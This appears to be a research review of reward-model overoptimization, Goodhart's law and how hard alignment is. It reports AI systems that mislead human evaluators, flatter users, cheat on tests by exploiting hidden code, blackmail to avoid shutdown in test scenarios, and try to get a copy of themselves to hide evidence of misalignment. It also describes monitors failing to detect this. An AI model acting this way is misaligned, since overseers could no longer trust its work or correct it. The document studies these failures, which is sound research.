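- Pan and colleagues compared agents after training, not at equal distance from a starting policy. A larger agent may simply have optimized its reward further, which mixes the effect of size with that of optimization.
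- A handwritten formula can contain one large loophole. A learned reward model probably has many smaller errors, and an average over many prompts smooths out the discovery of each one.
- The range of sizes was at least 20 times wider in the simulations, so a threshold was more likely to fall inside it.

Smooth formulas such as the 2022 laws cannot represent a sudden drop, and coefficients fitted below the threshold where the drop occurs would not predict it. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

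They also tested whether a developer could catch the switch by measuring how differently a new agent acts from a trusted one, using measures related to the KL divergence. One detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 89% of the time in a traffic task but only 45% of the time in the epidemic task. Guessing would achieve 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Distance from a trusted policy shows how much the behavior has changed, so it can miss a change that is small but harmful.

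### The same policy, optimized harder

Both studies predict that true quality eventually falls when developers optimize a policy harder against an unchanged reward model. The 2022 laws also predict how fast it falls, but only near the range in which the researchers fitted them. With the invented coefficients used earlier for reinforcement learning (α = 0.25 and β = 0.1), gold reward would be −0.4 at 250 nats, −3 at 1,000 nats and −21 at 10,000 nats. The last value is 21 standard deviations below the initial policy's average, and it is doubtful that any text would score that low. The formula sets no lower limit on gold reward, so its predictions must become wrong at some point as optimization continues.

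Under this prediction, more optimization can still help in some real runs. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with an answer-only judge and five KL coefficients from 0.1 to 0.002. The smallest coefficient, which constrains the policy least, gave the highest gold rating. Those policies had probably not passed their peak gold rating by the end of training.

Neither study shows how much harm strong optimization could do outside text. The 2022 study sets the initial policy's average reward to zero, so a negative reward means only that optimization made the answers worse than before. A useless summary leaves its reader about as well off as no summary, but an agent that runs software or equipment can leave people worse off than if nobody had deployed it.

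### A theorem about optimizing outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies that more dangerous case. It considers an agent whose reward depends only on what happens in the world, not on how the agent brings it about. The designer specifies a proxy reward once, and the agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

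The researchers call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two reference points. The first is the best true value a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. This can be fairly good, because a robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm. The second is the true value that results when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. This is close to zero in the cases that concern the researchers, because such an agent might rearrange the world completely.

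The theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information in bits ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL( threshold ‖ unrelated value )

Attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The bound uses its largest value over all outcomes. The KL term compares two coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one that does so with a probability close to the unrelated value. (The full theorem adds half a standard deviation to the unrelated value.)

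A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. In it, every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0), and each has the same small probability of being attainable.

1. Give every outcome one of L labels at random, where L is 1 divided by the attainability. Then draw one label, and let only the outcomes with that label be attainable.
2. The agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. The designer fixed the proxy before the draw, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first under most of the L labels.
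3. A proxy without information about the true reward would do this under each label only as often as safe outcomes occur. Raising that probability to the threshold requires at least as many bits as the KL term.
4. The outcomes under different labels have independent rewards, so information about one label does not help with another. The total is L times the KL term.

Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, the threshold is 0.5 and attainability is one in a billion. Then the KL term is about 9 bits, and the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. A labeler's choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons in the 2020 summarization project would fall short by a factor of about 140,000. If the agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, 9 bits might be enough. The requirement is so large because the designer needs a good plan for every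 situation the agent might face.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. It also assumes that the outcomes the agent can attain are independent of what the designer wants, that the agent knows its environment and optimizes perfectly, and that the proxy never changes.

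Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption of independent rewards in a second theorem. They group outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell share the same reward and rewards are independent between cells. The formula stays the same, but attainability now refers to reaching any outcome in a cell. They argue that this hardly helps the designer. Their argument assumes a deterministic environment in which the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a large cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

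Much depends on that supposition. If a cell contains a billion outcomes and each is independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, an agent can almost certainly reach at least one of them. Attainability is then close to 1, and the bound shrinks to a few bits. "The power grid stays on" describes an enormous number of possible histories, and a capable agent can usually reach some of them. Language models also learn a lot about what people want from ordinary text, and the bound includes information from any source.

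A third theorem matches the rising part of the overoptimization curve. It concerns an agent that maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from uninformed behavior, much as PPO with a KL penalty does. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then some proxy and some strength of optimization will make the agent do better than uninformed behavior, however little information the designer provides. The theorem does not show where the peak is, so a developer cannot use it to choose a KL coefficient.

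Aouad and colleagues built the model behind their data law from a similar setup, but in their version the gain levels off and need not turn into a loss, because their initial policy has the same average reward as the admissible answers. An agent with no useful information therefore loses nothing by choosing among them. Marklund and colleagues instead assume that uninformed behavior is much better than a typical attainable outcome. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe is about whether the present state of the world is that much better than the states a powerful agent could create.

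*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, bases the definition more directly on this question. The upper reference point is now the value if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. The lower value is typically far worse, because people evolved to suit conditions on Earth, such as the oxygen level, and have improved their surroundings for a long time. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the upper point. The closer an agent comes to the lower point, the more of these benefits it has undone.

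Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective from modern AI development. But they acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly optimize an objective in use. They leave open whether such a model behaves as if it did. They suggest reducing the risk by limiting the agent's capabilities or by updating the proxy as the agent acts and people respond. The theorems do not cover an objective that keeps changing, but the benefit of fresh labels in iterated training gives some reason to expect that updating would help.

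### Policies that look for flaws on purpose

The policies in both studies found the reward model's errors by trial and error. A more capable policy might work out what the reward model tends to miss and tailor its output to exploit that, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating their laws because later systems may become capable of this. They also consider it plausible that such behavior would cause abrupt changes that break the trends in their paper.

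Deliberate search could make the laws inaccurate because they measure KL distance from the initial policy. Suppose an initial policy accidentally exploits a certain flaw in one answer out of 1,000. Training it to do so every time takes 6.9 nats. If a more capable initial policy already recognizes the flaw and exploits it in one answer out of 10, training it to do so every time takes only 2.3 nats. The peak could then come much earlier, and a KL budget that was safe for the weaker policy would no longer be safe. Coefficients fitted to weaker policies can't predict this shift.

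*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that this kind of failure would be harder to catch. A policy with situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its circumstances such as how people train and evaluate it, could misbehave in ways that careful scrutiny would miss. In one of the paper's examples, a policy rewarded for creating widely used software might design addictive interfaces or bias the measurements of user feedback. This is an argument about future systems, not an experimental result. If it is right, the 2020 method of plotting human ratings against KL divergence becomes less reliable when developers need it most, because the policy would also be optimizing the ratings.

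### Work that judges cannot check

A policy can also mislead its judges without planning to, if they cannot tell good work from bad. The 2020 labelers could read a short post and check whether the summary was faithful to it. People who judge a long computer program or an answer about an unfamiliar text have a harder task, and they may approve whatever looks convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments with question answering and programming. The researchers knew the right answers to the questions and could run each program against a set of tests, so they could compare human approval with correctness. Models trained against an imperfect reward learned to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses and to persuade them even when the work was wrong.

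The researchers then tested whether a perfect reward would solve the problem. They rewarded models only for a correct answer, or for a program that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. When the models answered questions, the reward did not improve their explanations, which were generally unconvincing, so evaluators marked themselves as unsure.

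These results make human ratings, the vertical axis of the 2020 chart, a less reliable measure of quality on difficult tasks. Ratings could keep rising while the work stays wrong, so the chart would show no peak. They could also fall while the work improves, so the chart would falsely suggest overoptimization.

The 2022 design cannot represent either case, because it uses the gold score as the ground truth. If labelers favor persuasive mistakes, a reward model that predicts their choices more accurately will reward those mistakes too.

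## Have the predictions held, and what do they say about how hard alignment is?

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues already wanted to extend human feedback to tasks that people cannot easily check, where it is especially difficult to tell whether a system is doing what its designer intended. They suggested, as one approach, training AI systems to help people judge the work.

### What the researchers wrote beforehand

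Stiennon and colleagues also wrote that as AI systems grow more powerful and take on more important tasks, "the mistakes they make will likely become more subtle and safety-critical". A summarization model that makes up facts does little damage by comparison, and readers can catch the error by reading the article.

The researchers gave no date or rate for this warning, and they indicated its probability only with the word "likely". They also did not say how they would measure subtlety. As a result, we can only check whether events have moved in the direction they described.

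Even for summaries, they may have been too confident that people would notice errors. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries of passages missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made forecasts only about their own synthetic setting, not about any product or about when human ratings would fall. Their best-of-n law correctly predicted gold reward up to n = 60,000. Their estimate of the gains from repeated rounds of fresh labels matched the results poorly when Wolf and colleagues tested such rounds in 2025.

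In the online discussion of leogao's post about the 2022 paper, a reader asked whether ten reward models with 10 million parameters each would do better than a single one with 100 million. Someone replied with a guess that a simple ensemble would do a lot worse. Coste and colleagues later reported that ensembles did better than single models, but those single models were the same size as the ensemble's members, so the result does not settle the question.

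### A ChatGPT update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

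OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect how the models behave. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes such as fresher data and better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

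An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, the frank answer scores 0.14 points higher overall. At 50%, the flattering answer scores 0.10 points higher. The two answers tie at 37.5%, and training favors the flattering one at any weight above that.

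OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision.

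The case partly fits the pattern of 2020. The measures OpenAI relied on looked good while the model became worse by the company's own standards, and some people who used it could tell. But OpenAI had changed the proxy rather than just optimizing harder against the old one. It published no reward curve or KL divergence, so outsiders cannot tell whether quality had passed a peak. Predicting users' clicks more accurately might even have made the flattery worse. The failure looks more like a mismatch between what people reward in the moment and what serves them, and the 2022 experiment leaves out that mismatch.

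The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. Casper and colleagues describe this as a general problem: developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they approve of the results. Human approval is also the training signal, so the same errors tend to appear in training and evaluation. Users who give agreeable answers a thumbs-up will probably also like an agreeable model in a trial.

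The episode is mixed evidence for the 2020 warning. The flaw was subtle enough to pass OpenAI's checks, but the company recognized it after two days of public use. The possible harm was greater than that of a bad summary, since OpenAI mentions emotional over-reliance and risks to mental health. Stiennon and colleagues had warned that malicious actors could use human feedback to make people dependent on the technology, and in 2025 a similar concern arose without anyone intending harm.

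### A test score that depends on how cheating counts

A model can also raise its score on a capability test without doing the intended work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup.

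| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, so the resulting estimate is extremely uncertain. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

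The METR case resembles the 2020 result only in that a score can rise without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. It is not reward-model overoptimization, and the 2022 scaling laws do not cover it, because no learned model of human preferences produced the score and METR was measuring a finished model, not training one to score higher.

The case is relevant to the laws' assumption that models are too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. METR did not test whether such a model would exploit a learned reward model during training, so it is unknown how accurate the laws are for models like this.

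OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The case for an engineering cost

Some evidence suggests that overoptimization is a problem engineers can measure and reduce. The 2022 scaling laws let developers predict how much a larger reward model will help, and collecting more comparisons or fresh labels also delays the decline in true quality. A developer who measures true quality during training can stop near its peak.

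Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) makes the strongest recent case for this kind of optimism, though it covers misbehavior in general, not only reward models. Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, had grown nervous in early 2025 because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and lying. In test scenarios, most would also use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He now says the internal memo he wrote about this did not age well.

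Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehavior and another judges the outcome. Anthropic's Claude models improved on this measure with each release he compares between May and November 2025. To stop behavior such as blackmail, a colleague prepared some training examples, prompts for reinforcement learning and artificial data for reward modeling. Leike reports that this misbehavior then fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

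The audit score is itself a proxy, and Anthropic uses it to guide its fixes. A model could score well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Leike's team investigated this by examining the model's internals, and it removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests. The model ended up less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness has some effect but played a fairly minor role in the improvement. He was assessing his own employer's models, and he calls the audits "very imperfect".

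Boaz Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a similar trend, in which more capable models have been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But Barak does not think alignment has improved enough to match the higher stakes of more capable systems.

### The case that every fixed proxy fails

Casper and colleagues are more pessimistic about training on human feedback. They class reward hacking as a fundamental problem, which would require a different kind of method to solve, rather than a tractable one that better practice could solve. Their reason is that reward models are bound to be imperfect. Many different reward models can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data, and a reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what benefits them.

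Theory gives some support to the claim that optimizing a fixed proxy eventually does harm, and many of the experiments fit it, but it is too strong to say that this must happen with every fixed proxy. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and colleagues that unhackable proxies, meaning those where raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, are very rare in complex environments. But a proxy counts as hackable if it fails for at least one possible change in the policy, and training might never make that change. In the theoretical model behind Aouad and colleagues' data law, optimizing a well-constructed fixed proxy makes the gain level off without a decline.

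A stronger argument is that the failures researchers have seen may be unusually easy ones. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) uses a scale of difficulty by his Anthropic colleague Chris Olah. The scale runs from trivial problems, through the steam engine and the Apollo program, to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Hubinger thinks current models are mostly well aligned. If the only task is to remove misbehavior that people can detect, including reward hacking, he places alignment at the easy end and expects developers to succeed.

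The overoptimized summaries of 2020 belong at the easy end of that scale because people could see that they were bad. OpenAI could therefore find where quality began to decline, and labelers could have marked such summaries down in the next round of training. If a flaw raised the score and no judge noticed it, developers would not know when to stop optimizing or which labels to correct. Hubinger believes the evidence so far has not ruled out that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program.

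### The case that the studies miss the hard part

Both studies treat their judge as reliable. In the post, leogao argues that this leaves out much of the problem, because the mismatch between labels and human intent "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the task of giving a system an objective that matches what people want.

A reply under the post distinguishes this mismatch from errors caused by unfamiliar text or by an imperfect fit to the labels. The 2022 experiment covers only those last two kinds of error.

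According to the same reply, regularization, which keeps a model simple or close to its starting point, can't fully solve Goodhart's law because it fails if the simplest rule that fits the labels is a bad one. For example, a model might learn to report whatever a human observer would believe, even when it has information that the belief is false.

Even careful judges can produce misleading labels. In an example from Casper and colleagues, people always recognize that action A is worth 1 point. Action B is worth 10, but they notice its value only 40% of the time and otherwise score it 0. They therefore prefer A in 60% of comparisons, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will rank A above B.

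Hubinger argues that developers have not yet really had to oversee systems smarter than themselves. People can still understand what current models do, though they sometimes need AI help to review long records. When reviewers can establish the truth, developers can find a problem, try a fix and check the result. Most of the evidence that overoptimization is manageable comes from settings like this.

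Even if every reward in training is correct, a model can learn a wrong goal that happens to earn the same rewards. Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because acquiring resources and influence helps with almost any of them. In early 2024, he gave a 20–25% chance that this would be a catastrophic problem, and he thinks developers have hardly encountered it yet. The overoptimization curves provide little evidence for or against his estimate because they measure the quality of a model's outputs, not the goals behind them.

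### Where these views really differ

Gao and colleagues' curves and Casper and colleagues' survey both indicate that strong optimization against a flawed, unchanging reward tends to do harm. But developers can update the reward. When the policy moves to outputs where the reward model is inaccurate, Casper and colleagues consider the problem tractable and note that developers usually solve it by collecting fresh labels. Wolf and colleagues' experiment supports this, at least for training that restarts from the initial policy in each round. However, the remedy requires a judge who can label the new outputs correctly, and the simulated judge in Wolf and colleagues' experiment was correct by definition.

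People also disagree about what a fall in visible misbehavior means. Leike takes it mainly as progress. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It was reassured that Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR partly credited this openness to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. But OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

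A drop in detected misbehavior doesn't show whether misbehavior became rarer or harder to detect. Suppose tests initially catch half of all misbehavior, and the share of runs in which they detect some falls from 10% to 1%. The true rate may have fallen from 20% to 2%, or it may have stayed at 20% while the tests' detection rate fell from 50% to 5%. Researchers can tell which happened only if they know how much misbehavior the tests miss.

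Researchers can check whether tests detect misalignment by building what Hubinger calls model organisms, models they deliberately make misaligned so that they know what a test should find. Leike's check on test awareness is also relevant, but it covers only Anthropic's models. The GPT-4o update supports both sides to some extent, because OpenAI's tests missed the flaw but ordinary use exposed it within days.

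The deepest disagreement concerns work that people cannot judge. Leike does not claim to have solved this problem. He writes that researchers still do alignment "on easy mode", and that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers. His plan is for developers to build a model that is about as good at alignment research as people are and whose work people can still understand. They would then use it to solve the harder problem, rather than supervise a superhuman system directly.

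*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises several objections to this kind of plan. The work may involve arguments that people cannot evaluate, so the research agents would have to be reliable at tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents that share parameters, training data and training methods may also make more similar errors than human researchers do, a weakness they share with ensembles of reward models.

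A reader commenting on Leike's essay adds that researchers make judgment calls throughout their work, from structuring code to choosing which results to plot. Nobody could check all of these separately. Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but he also wants people to keep working on the hard parts, partly because the automated researcher must itself be aligned.

Experiments on how well people judge model outputs bear directly on this disagreement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed that models can learn to mislead the people judging them, but the problem may be solvable, because better assistance might help people notice persuasive mistakes. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues proposed having AI systems help with judging, which researchers can test on tasks whose answers they already know. If the help let people catch errors they now miss, and kept doing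 so as the policy became stronger, Leike's plan would look much more credible.
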